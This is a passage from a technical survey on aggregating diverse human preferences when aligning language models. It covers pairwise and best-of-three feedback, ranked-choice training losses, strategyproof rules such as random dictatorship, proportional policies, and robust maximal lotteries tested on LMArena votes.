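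An example from Halpern and colleagues shows why a developer might need to know which of two answers is divisive. Answer y has a utility of 2 for everyone, while y′ has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The average is 2 for both, but Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is higher for y because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The developer cannot tell which answer is divisive from a single comparison per person. Repeating the same comparison would not help, because swapping the utilities of y and y′ would produce the same mixture of preferences. The developer needs a third answer to compare them with. If everyone values it at 2, each person will choose at random between it and y, but consistently between it and y′.

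### One comparison reveals the average, two reveal the spread

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out what a given number of comparisons can reveal if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They represent each person's weights as a vector θ of length 1. They assume that people always pick the answer they value more, and that the developer can find two answers that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space.

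One comparison per person is then enough to find the average of θ over the population. For each person, the developer draws a random direction q of length 1 and shows two answers that differ in that direction. The developer records q if the person prefers the first answer and zero otherwise. The average record over all directions is c · θ, because the components perpendicular to θ cancel. The constant c depends only on the number of features (with two features it is 1/π). Averaging the records over people and dividing by c gives the average weights, which determine the answer with the highest average utility. The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

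This result is compatible with the previous section, in which win rates could not reveal average utility, because Ge and colleagues give every θ the same length. That assumption excludes populations in which a few people care a great deal and the rest hardly at all, which is the pattern behind the worst cases for both RLHF and NLHF. It also reconciles the result with *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which calls it impossible to learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

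Even with this assumption, one comparison per person doesn't show how people differ. Suppose half of one population wants long answers and half wants short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another population, half want formal answers and half informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Every possible comparison splits both populations evenly. But a developer who wants to avoid very unhappy users should choose a medium length in the first population and a neutral tone in the second.

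The developer can tell the two populations apart by asking the same person two questions. The first is a choice between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and the second is a choice between a long informal answer and a short formal one. In the first population, people who choose the long answer the first time choose the long one again. In the second, they switch to the short one because they chose the first answer for its formality.

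Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of θ. A single graded comparison, in which people report whether their preference exceeds a certain strength, is also enough for almost any threshold, but the developer must then control the size of the difference between the two answers as well as its direction. Knowing the distribution, a developer could maximise average utility minus a penalty for the spread of utilities, approximate Nash welfare, or choose a small set of answers so that most people like at least one.

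Estimating finer details of the distribution from two comparisons per person requires a large sample. With 15 features, the sample size known to suffice for estimating averages of products of three weights grows with 16¹¹, about 18 trillion, if each person answers two questions, and with 15², or 225, if each answers three. These are upper bounds without their constant factors, but they suggest that asking each person another question helps far more than adding people. The assumption about directions is also hard to meet for text, because it can be hard to write two answers that differ only in clarity.

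### The best of three answers

Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis studied a similar linear model in which people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Halpern and colleagues report that this work also found that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two answers a more egalitarian objective should favour. The subtitle of the Chidambaram paper, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, refers to feedback on three answers at once. An and Du describe related training methods that alternate between estimating each annotator's hidden type and improving a separate policy for each type.

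Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. In one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both populations. But when asked for the best of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, and nobody in the second picks A.

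| Population | Pick A | Pick B | Pick C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half B, A, C and half C, A, B | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The answer that nobody picks is a compromise that everyone ranks second. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.9 and 0, a policy that always gives the compromise has an average utility of 0.9, while always giving either of the other answers averages 0.5 or less. The best-of-three votes alone would count against the compromise, so the developer has to combine them with the pairwise win rates to see its value.

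Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved a general version of this. They assume that people's utilities for n answers follow a joint normal distribution. Its correlations describe whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Pairwise win rates are then

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / s(y, y′)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ(y) is the average utility of y, and s(y, y′) is the standard deviation of the utility difference. A win rate of 60% could come from a small average difference on which people mostly agree or a large one on which they disagree widely. With three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same win rates.

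Best-of-three choices remove this ambiguity, apart from a shift and rescaling of the utilities that never affects choices. For any three answers i, j and k,

P(i ≻ j ≻ k) = P(j ≻ k) − P(j is the best of the three),

because someone who prefers j to k either ranks i above both or picks j as the best. Pairs and best-of-three choices together therefore give the share of each of the six rankings, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine the distribution.

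They also give an estimation method that is guaranteed to reach an error of ε with a sample size that grows as n²/ε², and no method can improve on that rate. But the guaranteed sample size also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the share of the rarest ranking of any three answers. If γ is 10%, this factor is 10²⁴, so the theorem offers little practical assurance.

In their experiments, a model used a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. On artificial data in which correlations were the only useful information, the model reached 79% accuracy after training on best-of-three choices, but only 50% after training on pairs. The gains were smaller on real data. In a survey of sushi preferences in which everyone ranked every item, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices and 65% with pairs, but a simple model without correlations reached 66%. For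 jokes, the simple model and the best-of-three model both reached 61%.

The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. When the menu had room for two kinds of sushi, the simple model chose two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The model with correlations replaced one of them with sea urchin, a divisive item, and more people found their favourite on the menu.

### Ties, acceptable answers and response times

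Best-of-three choices are one form of set-valued feedback. A developer can also let annotators declare a tie, which would separate an indifferent population from a divided one with a single question. If annotators must choose, the win rate doesn't show how many were indifferent. If indifferent annotators choose at random, a 60% win rate could mean that nobody is indifferent, or that 80% are and the other 20% all prefer the same answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it reflects indifference hidden by a forced choice.

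A maximal lottery is the same in either case, but a rule that considers how much people care has to tell the two apart. Ordinary DPO cannot make use of ties, as *TODO* (2024) points out, because its loss needs a winner and a loser. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds a third outcome using the Davidson model. The probabilities of a win for y, a win for y′ and a tie are then in proportion to

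e^r(y), e^r(y′) and ν · e^((r(y) + r(y′))/2),

where ν controls how common ties are. A tie is most likely when the two rewards are equal, so a recorded tie pulls them together. This is still a model with one reward per answer. It would treat the divided population as people who all value the two answers equally but rarely report ties.

Annotators can also mark every answer they find acceptable. If people in the first population of the table accept their top two answers, everyone accepts B, but only half accept A and half accept C, so their marks show directly that B is the compromise. But people have different standards, and someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has no influence on the result.

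Response times may reveal how strongly people feel without any extra question. Halpern and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 by Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah and co-authors on using them to estimate preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The choices follow the same logistic curve as before, and someone with a utility gap of d takes on average

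tanh(βd/2) / (βd/2)

times as long as someone who is indifferent. With β = 5 and a gap of 1, this is 39%, so the divided population would answer in well under half the time. For answers that take minutes to read, however, reading speed and interruptions may hide such differences.

### What a ranking loses when developers split it into pairs

Most training methods accept only pairs, so developers convert richer feedback into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues turned each ranking into all the pairs it implied. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst.

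Splitting a ranking into all its pairs preserves the win rates but loses the connections between the pairs. The two populations that rank A, B and C in opposite orders would produce identical pairs. Keeping only some of the pairs can also distort the win rates, as in the example of the eleven annotators.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
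| All three | 73% | 73% | 55% |
| Best against each of the others | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| Best against worst | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If only the best answer's wins are recorded, the cycle disappears and A seems to beat both other answers. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many annotators put them first, which is plurality voting rather than the Borda rule. If only the comparison between each annotator's best and worst answers is recorded, all three majorities are reversed and appear unanimous. For example, eight annotators prefer A to B, but none of them ranks A first and B last, so their preference never enters the data. The three who prefer B to A all rank B first and A last, so every recorded comparison between A and B favors B.

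A preference model does not correct this, because it can handle uneven sampling of pairs only if the sampling does not depend on the annotators' opinions, and here it does. The problem does not arise when a single reward model scores all the answers, since there is then only one ranking.

### Training directly on ranked choices

Tang and Feng avoid the conversion by training the policy on the choice itself. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), keeps DPO's implied reward τ · h(y), where h(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a model of how people choose from a set S. In the multinomial logit model, an annotator picks y* from S with probability

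exp(τ · h(y*)) / Σ exp(τ · h(y)), summed over all answers y in S.

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithm of this probability over all recorded choices. If S has two answers, this is the DPO loss. For a ranking of the top k answers, the loss sums the same term over k successive choices, as in the Luce model.

Their other choice model, Mallows-RMJ, assumes a central ranking of the answers. An annotator picks an answer with probability proportional to φ^m, where φ is between 0 and 1 and m is the number of answers in S that the central ranking places higher. With φ = 0.5 and three answers, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. They depend only on positions, not on how much better one answer is than another. For a recorded choice y*, the policy minimises a smooth version of m,

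Σ σ(τ · h(y) − τ · h(y*)), summed over the other answers in S,

multiplied by a weight that is larger for prompts on which choices are more predictable. The training step is largest when the policy rates the chosen answer and a rival almost equally, and small when it rates the chosen answer far lower. DPO makes its largest steps in the second case, so a few mistaken labels can do it more harm.

Tang and Feng tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the trained policies' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval and with an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions.

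| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
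| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Splitting the top-two rankings into pairs put DPO six to nine percentage points behind the multinomial logit loss. Other results give less support for asking annotators richer questions. Mallows-RMJ gained most of its advantage over DPO when both used ordinary pairs, so the choice model contributed more than the form of the feedback. When adjusted for length, the best RCPO method led DPO by less than one point, which suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer answers. Ranking more than the top two of five brought no clear improvement.

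RCPO still assumes one underlying ordering for everyone. Its first assumption is that choices depend on the prompt and the set of answers only through a single reward per answer, and Mallows-RMJ has a single central ranking. The multinomial logit model, fitted to the full rankings of the eleven annotators, predicts that 38% prefer C to A, although 55% do. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because one reward model supplied all the feedback, so there was no disagreement between annotators to capture.

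### Who answers, and whether the labels stay linked

A developer also decides whom to ask and how often. Suppose the three annotators who rank C, A, B each label three times as many pairs as each of the others. C then beats A with 12 of 17 votes and B with 9 of 17, and it has the highest Borda score. Both RLHF with a weak KL penalty and NLHF would choose C, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF implicitly weights people in this way, through who enters the pool of annotators.

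If each label includes an identifier for its annotator, the developer can correct such an imbalance by giving every person equal weight. But Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without these identifiers. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries can still work, since they require only win rates. Nash welfare, penalties for inequality and methods that look for hidden types of annotators require a record of which judgements came from the same person. In the example about length and tone, deleting the identifiers would leave two 50% splits and no way to link each person's two answers.

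A ranking or a best-of-three choice keeps some of this information even without identifiers, because each record contains one person's judgement of several answers. It does not link that person's views on different prompts, but a random code for each annotator would do so without the developer having to store names.

### A group can gain by lying under the maximal lottery

So far we have assumed that annotators report their preferences honestly, though with some noise. Paid contractors usually have little reason to misreport them, but people who help decide how a widely used model discusses a political question may have a reason to.

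A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a result they truly like better by misreporting their preferences. The maximal lottery is not strategyproof. Suppose that, among the eleven annotators, two of the five who rank A, B, C claim to prefer B to A. A's lead over B then shrinks from five votes to one, and the other margins stay the same.

| Annotators who falsely rank B above A | A | B | C |
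|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| One | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Two | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Three or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two liars made their favourite answer, A, much more likely by ranking it lower. The lottery must not lose to a rival that always gives B, so A's wins over B have to make up for C's losses to B. When A's lead over B shrinks, the lottery must give C, the liars' least favourite answer, less often. Their favourite becomes more likely and their least favourite less likely, so they gain whatever their exact utilities are.

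The lie is also risky, because if a third annotator joins in, B beats both other answers and gets all the probability. A KL penalty also changes who benefits. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the two-person lie lowers A's probability from 51% to 41% and raises B's from 21% to 43%. If C is worth nothing to them, annotators then benefit only if they value B at nearly half as much as A or more. To benefit from lying, a group would need to know the margins, the penalty and what others will report.

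### Gibbard's theorem and random dictatorship

In 1977 Allan Gibbard proved that few randomised rules stop annotators from gaining by lying about their rankings. Suppose there are at least three possible answers, annotators may have any ranking, and the rule must give an answer with certainty if everyone ranks it first. The only strategyproof rules are then random dictatorships, which draw one annotator with probabilities fixed in advance and give that annotator's top answer. A lie counts as profitable here if it raises the annotator's expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits their ranking.

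Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by lying. An annotator's report affects the outcome only if the rule draws that annotator, who then gets whatever they named.

The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything below first place. In the population where half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A, it never chooses B, even if everyone values B at 0.9. Each person gets their favourite half the time and their least favourite otherwise, for an average utility of 0.5. If they all agreed to name B, everyone would get 0.9, so a group can still gain by misreporting together. But such an agreement would be fragile, because each member would do better by breaking it.

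### What truthfulness costs

Gibbard's theorem assumes that annotators could hold any ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues found additional strategyproof rules by assuming that utilities are linear in known features and that the policy faces a series of choices between two given answers. They prove that a developer can settle each choice by a separate vote, including a simple majority vote. An annotator can only push each choice towards one of the two answers, so their best strategy is to vote for the one they prefer. The rule must ignore how strongly annotators feel, or they could gain by exaggerating. With three or more answers to the same prompt, majority votes can again form a cycle, and this approach no longer works directly.

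In this setting, random dictatorship can use a single policy instead of a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a policy that chooses between answers at random, with suitable probabilities, can give each person the same expected utility as random dictatorship would, to any desired accuracy.

They also show that ordinary RLHF can have the same effect. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, each annotator supplies an equal share of the labels on every question, and the training questions match those asked in deployment, then the fitted model gives everyone the same expected utility as random dictatorship, so nobody gains by lying. This holds for a model that chooses between two answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, but not for a policy that almost always picks an answer whose reward is only slightly higher.

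In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average utility. Suppose one person in a hundred values A at 1 and B at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at barely more than 0. Always choosing A gives an average utility of 0.01. Random dictatorship chooses A only 1% of the time, so it achieves about a hundredth of that. A majority vote would never choose A.

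Preferences were less extreme in the real data Wojtowicz and colleagues used to compare the rules, which covered people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible average utility on all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. When people's choices were highly consistent, it also spread utility more evenly than either RLHF or the policy with the highest average utility. Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, however, all three policies left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The comparison reduced each answer to 15 features and assumed the fitted preferences were true, so it measures how much utility is lost under the rule, not how people would behave if they had something to gain.

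Thomas Kleine Buening and co-authors studied manipulation of the noisy comparisons themselves. Their method, the Median-of-MLEs, is approximately strategyproof. It relies on a median of maximum-likelihood estimates, which is much harder to move by exaggeration than an average. Suppose five annotators' weights for longer answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one behaves as if theirs were 100, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median remains 3. A median can also overlook strong preferences. If three annotators have a weight of −0.1 and two have a weight of 1, the median favours shorter answers, although longer ones would have the higher average utility. (Population-proportional alignment takes another approach and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.)

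## How can a policy serve minorities as well as majorities?

Three of the eleven annotators rank B first. RLHF with a very weak KL penalty almost never produces B, and the maximal lottery produces it only one time in eleven. Other policies would serve these three better but other annotators worse.

### Four policies from the same rankings

The table compares four aims a developer might have. The three columns on the right show the average utility of each group, assuming everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0.

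| Aim | A | B | C | Five who rank A, B, C | Three who rank B, C, A | Three who rank C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average win rate (Borda) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| No rival wins on average (maximal lottery) | 5/11 | 1/11 | 5/11 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Shares by first choice | 5/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

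The first two rows repeat earlier results, and the third, which matches random dictatorship, counts how many annotators put each answer first.

For the last row, suppose the policy gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. The groups' utilities are then a + b/2, b + c/2 and c + a/2. These always add up to 1.5, so the lowest cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when the three probabilities are equal. Equal probabilities would still maximize the lowest utility if people gave their middle choice a different value, as long as it was the same for all three groups.

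The right row depends on whether a larger group should be able to outvote a smaller one, should get a larger share, or should get no advantage from its size. More data would not settle the choice, because all four rows use the same complete rankings.

### Estimating group sizes from pairwise comparisons

A developer who asked every annotator for a favourite could count the votes, but most datasets contain only pairwise comparisons. Changing the payoff in NLHF does not solve the problem in general, because Shi and colleagues proved that a broad class of payoffs cannot match every set of target probabilities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead works out what can be inferred about the size of each group from pairwise win rates.

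Everyone who ranks y first prefers y in every comparison. The share of such people, w(y), therefore cannot exceed any of y's win rates:

w(y) ≤ κ(y), where κ(y) = min P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′.

Among the eleven annotators, A wins 8/11 against B and 5/11 against C, so its ceiling κ(A) is 5/11. B wins 3/11 against A and 8/11 against C, and C wins 6/11 against A and 3/11 against B, so both have a ceiling of 3/11. The ceilings add up to 1. The true first-choice shares also add up to 1, so each share must equal its ceiling, and the win rates determine the shares exactly.

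Usually the ceilings add up to more than 1. Kim and colleagues then divide each ceiling by the total:

π(y) = κ(y) / Σ κ(y′), summed over all answers y′.

Every answer gets at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the ceilings. The developer can compute this sum from the win rates and so knows how strong the guarantee is.

The guarantee cannot always be strong. In the first of the two earlier populations, half the people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every win rate is 50% in both, so the policy gives each answer a third, although nobody in the first ranks B first and nobody in the second ranks A first. Kim and colleagues prove that, with n answers, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/n of its share. That limit is two thirds with three answers and 2% with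 100.

The method also gives an answer more total probability when the policy can phrase it in more ways, a weakness that matters particularly for text. Suppose the policy can phrase C in ten ways, and annotators split evenly whenever they compare two versions. Each version still has a ceiling of 3/11, because its worst result is against B. Together, the ten versions get 30/38 of the probability, or 79%, though only three of the eleven annotators support C. Under a maximal lottery, adding these versions would not change C's total. A developer who wants proportional shares therefore has to group answers by content before calculating the ceilings.

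### What the proportional policy guarantees

Kim and colleagues require a policy to have four properties. Monotonicity means that an answer cannot become less likely because someone ranks it higher. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers answer y to answer z, the policy gives y at least as often as z. Population-proportional alignment means that each answer's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences.

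| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulation | Needs only win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The earlier example of lying under the maximal lottery also shows that the lottery fails monotonicity. When two of A's supporters falsely ranked B above A, A's probability rose from 45% to 71%. If they switch back to their true rankings, they move A up, and its probability falls back to 45%.

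Under the proportional policy, a group with share w and ceiling κ can raise its favourite's probability to at most κ / (κ + 1 − w), which never exceeds (1 + w)/2. For A's supporters the limit is 5/11, which they already have. But the limit applies only to the favourite, so they can still gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of them again rank B above A, the ceilings of A, B and C become 5/11, 5/11 and 3/11, and the policy gives A and B 38% each and C 23%. A and C both become less likely than before, and B more likely. If C is worth nothing to the two liars, they gain whenever they value B at more than 0.625 times as much as A.

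Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner, because that can leave a 49% minority with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting λ that moves between the two aims:

π(y) ∝ κ(y) · exp(λ · κ(y)).

With λ = 0 this is the proportional policy. As λ grows, the answer with the highest ceiling gets nearly all the probability. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that answer, because its ceiling is above 50% and every other answer's is below 50%. For the eleven annotators, who have no Condorcet winner, λ = 10 gives A 84% and the other two answers 8% each.

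### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured its win rate against a uniform policy and its proportionality level, which is the lowest ratio of an answer's probability to the share of people who rank it first. A level of 1 means exact proportionality, and 0 means that some group never gets its favourite. RLHF and NLHF won 78% and 77% of comparisons, but both had a level of 0. The proportional policy won 60% and had a level of 0.49. Its ceilings averaged 0.189 per film, so they added up to about 3.8 and guaranteed a level of only 0.26. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under the proportional method with λ = 1.

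To apply the method to language models, the developer needs each answer's lowest win rate but cannot compare the answer with every other text. Kim and colleagues therefore train a selector, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and looks for the rival answer most likely to beat it. They then train the policy towards the probabilities that the estimated ceilings imply. The method takes about as much computation as RLHF.

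Three experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. In one, 1,000 simulated annotators compared ten colours. In another, 80% of a simulated population preferred answers at primary-school level and 20% preferred answers at doctoral level. In the third, 80% preferred a friendly style and 20% an unfriendly one. The win rates below are against the original model.

| Experiment | Win rate, proportional policy | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional policy | Proportionality, DPO |
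|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The colour experiment shows the expected trade-off most clearly. The results with two kinds of answer are weaker than they look. In theory, the ceilings would be 80% and 20%, and the policy would be exactly proportional. If the minority is the group that falls short, a level of 0.50 means its style appears in about 10% of answers instead of 20%, and 0.14 means about 3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers. The KL penalty may also have contributed.

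### When a small change in the population moves the lottery

A developer can instead require a policy to do well against every rival within every group, not just overall. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* for ranking language models on public leaderboards. In their setting, a lottery is a probability distribution over models.

In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers make up 51% of the population, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. If they make up 49%, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 49.5% each and model 2 the remaining 1%. A two-point change in the share of English speakers therefore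 moves about half the probability. With 51% English speakers, Spanish speakers always get model 1, although most of them prefer model 3.

A robust lottery is the solution p of

max_p min_w min_q Σ w_k · M_k(p, q),

where M_k(p, q) is the expected majority margin of p over a rival lottery q in group k, and w_k is the weight of that group. The minimum over w covers all weights that the developer considers plausible. Khalaf and colleagues allow a fraction ρ of the total weight to move between groups. With ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, while with ρ = 1 only the worst result in any group counts. For a fixed set of models, a linear program finds the solution.

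With ρ = 1, the robust lottery for the English and Spanish speakers gives model 1 two thirds of the probability and model 2 one third. It includes model 2 because Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3. No rival wins more than 60% of comparisons against this lottery in either group, whereas model 3 wins 80% against model 1 alone among Spanish speakers. For the eleven annotators, grouped by ranking, ρ = 0.1 gives A about 51%, B 12% and C 38%, and ρ = 1 gives each answer a third.

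Robust lotteries keep some properties of maximal lotteries. If an answer beats or ties with every other answer in every group, always giving that answer is a robust lottery. Adding exact or inferior copies of an answer does not change the total probability of the others. But they lose population-consistency, because merging two populations can change which group is worst off.

### Votes by prompt language

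Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) cast between April and July 2025. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese.

The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with ρ = 1 spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, a larger ρ raised the win rate guaranteed to the worst-served language group and slightly lowered the guarantee for the best-served. The gap between training and test win rates also shrank, from about six percentage points to two. Votes from another leaderboard, HUMAINE, grouped by ethnicity, showed a similar pattern.

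Some of the apparent disagreement between languages comes from very few votes. A majority on English prompts preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while majorities on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts preferred Gemini. But this pair had only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese comparisons. The robust lottery depends most on the groups with the worst results, so an unlucky sample from a small group can change it a lot.

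Khalaf and colleagues also prove how large ρ must be to allow for sampling error in the group weights. For 37,109 votes and four groups, their formula gives a ρ of about 0.02 at 95% confidence. A much larger ρ therefore has to reflect either an expected change in the population or a decision to protect small groups.

### Training a robust policy

To train a policy in this way, a developer would need to know which group each comparison came from, and would need a preference model that predicts win rates separately for each group. The opponent would also have to change, because in NLHF a policy can train against itself since both players face the same payoffs, whereas in the robust game the opponent also chooses the group that judges the comparison. The developer could train one opponent per group, and after each round put more weight on the group in which the main policy loses most often.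 The earlier convergence theorems would not automatically apply, and errors in the preference model for a small group could strongly influence the whole policy.

Prompt language would often be a poor way to define groups for robust training. A policy's answer depends on the prompt, so it can answer Polish prompts differently from English ones, whereas a leaderboard must provide one lottery for everyone. Robust training matters when people with the same prompt want different answers and the policy has no information about who is asking.

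The objective can also exclude compromises. When half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, the robust lottery with ρ = 1 never gives B, because each group always prefers its first choice to B. If everyone values B at 0.9, this is as wasteful as random dictatorship. To protect the worst-off in terms of utility rather than win rates, a developer needs information about how much people value each answer.

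### Maximin training and ensembles of rewards

One approach is to fit a separate reward for each group, which Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. According to Kim and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF learns these rewards with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward. It then trains the policy to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups.

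Maximin training could choose the compromise in the last example, but it depends on comparing rewards between groups. Suppose each group among the eleven annotators cares only about its favourite answer. If the groups' rewards are on the same scale, maximin training gives each answer a probability of one third. If A's supporters choose more consistently, so that their fitted rewards are twice as large, A gets only 20% and the other two answers get 40% each. A loses probability because its supporters were more consistent, even if they care no more than the others.

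An ensemble keeps several rewards without combining them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of rewards such that, for every pair of answers, the share of rewards favouring one answer matches the share of annotators who do. The method does not require group labels for the annotators. For the eleven annotators, three rewards that rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with weights 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11 respectively, would match every win rate.

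Each reward leads to its own policy, so the developer still has to decide how to use these policies. Halpern and colleagues list several options: showing the user several answers, combining them into a consensus statement, picking the policy that fits the user's stated preference, or drawing a policy at random. With a random draw, each answer would appear in proportion to how many of the eleven annotators rank it first. But different ensembles can match the same win rates and still favour different answers, as in the two populations where every comparison splits evenly. The limit on proportional policies therefore applies here too, unless the developer has more information than pairwise win rates.

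### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies a setting in which each person has a reward function and the developer must choose one policy for everyone. Doubling one person's rewards does not change which policies that person prefers, but it can change which policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. The developer can avoid comparing people's reward scales by using each person's rewards only to rank policies.

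Alamdari and colleagues score a policy for each person by the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric shape, and the fraction is the volume of the part the person likes less divided by the total volume. For a single prompt with three answers, the shape is a triangle, and each point in it gives the probabilities (a, b, c) of the three answers.

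Standard voting rules can work with these scores. Borda picks the policy with the highest total score, and approval voting picks one that is in the top 10%, say, for as many people as possible. Max-quantile fairness picks the policy that gives the worst-off person the highest score. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%.

If the eleven annotators value their middle choice at 0.5, max-quantile fairness gives each answer a probability of one third, and each annotator prefers this policy to half of all policies. Borda gives A 85% and C 15%, whereas applying it to the answers themselves gives only A, because mixtures of answers now count as options too.

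Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation in which an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse and expressed their rewards on different scales. The Gini index measures inequality between their outcomes, with 0 meaning perfect equality. The index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total reward, 0.29 for the one that maximised the lowest reward, and about 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile fairness.

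The approach would be hard to apply to a language model. The developer would need a reward function for each person, and some of the rules are computationally hard even in small settings. The scores of two sensible policies would also hardly differ, because almost all possible policies produce gibberish and everyone would prefer any sensible policy to nearly all of them. The developer could instead compare each policy only with variations on the reference policy, but the choice of variations would then affect the outcome.

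### Arguments for each aim

Majority rule pleases more people in each comparison, and it is a natural choice when one answer is better and annotators make independent mistakes. But the same people may lose repeatedly across prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe how strong optimisation can make this worse through preference collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few favoured answers and amplifies majority views.

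Borda can be less harsh on minorities because it sometimes picks a compromise, though Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

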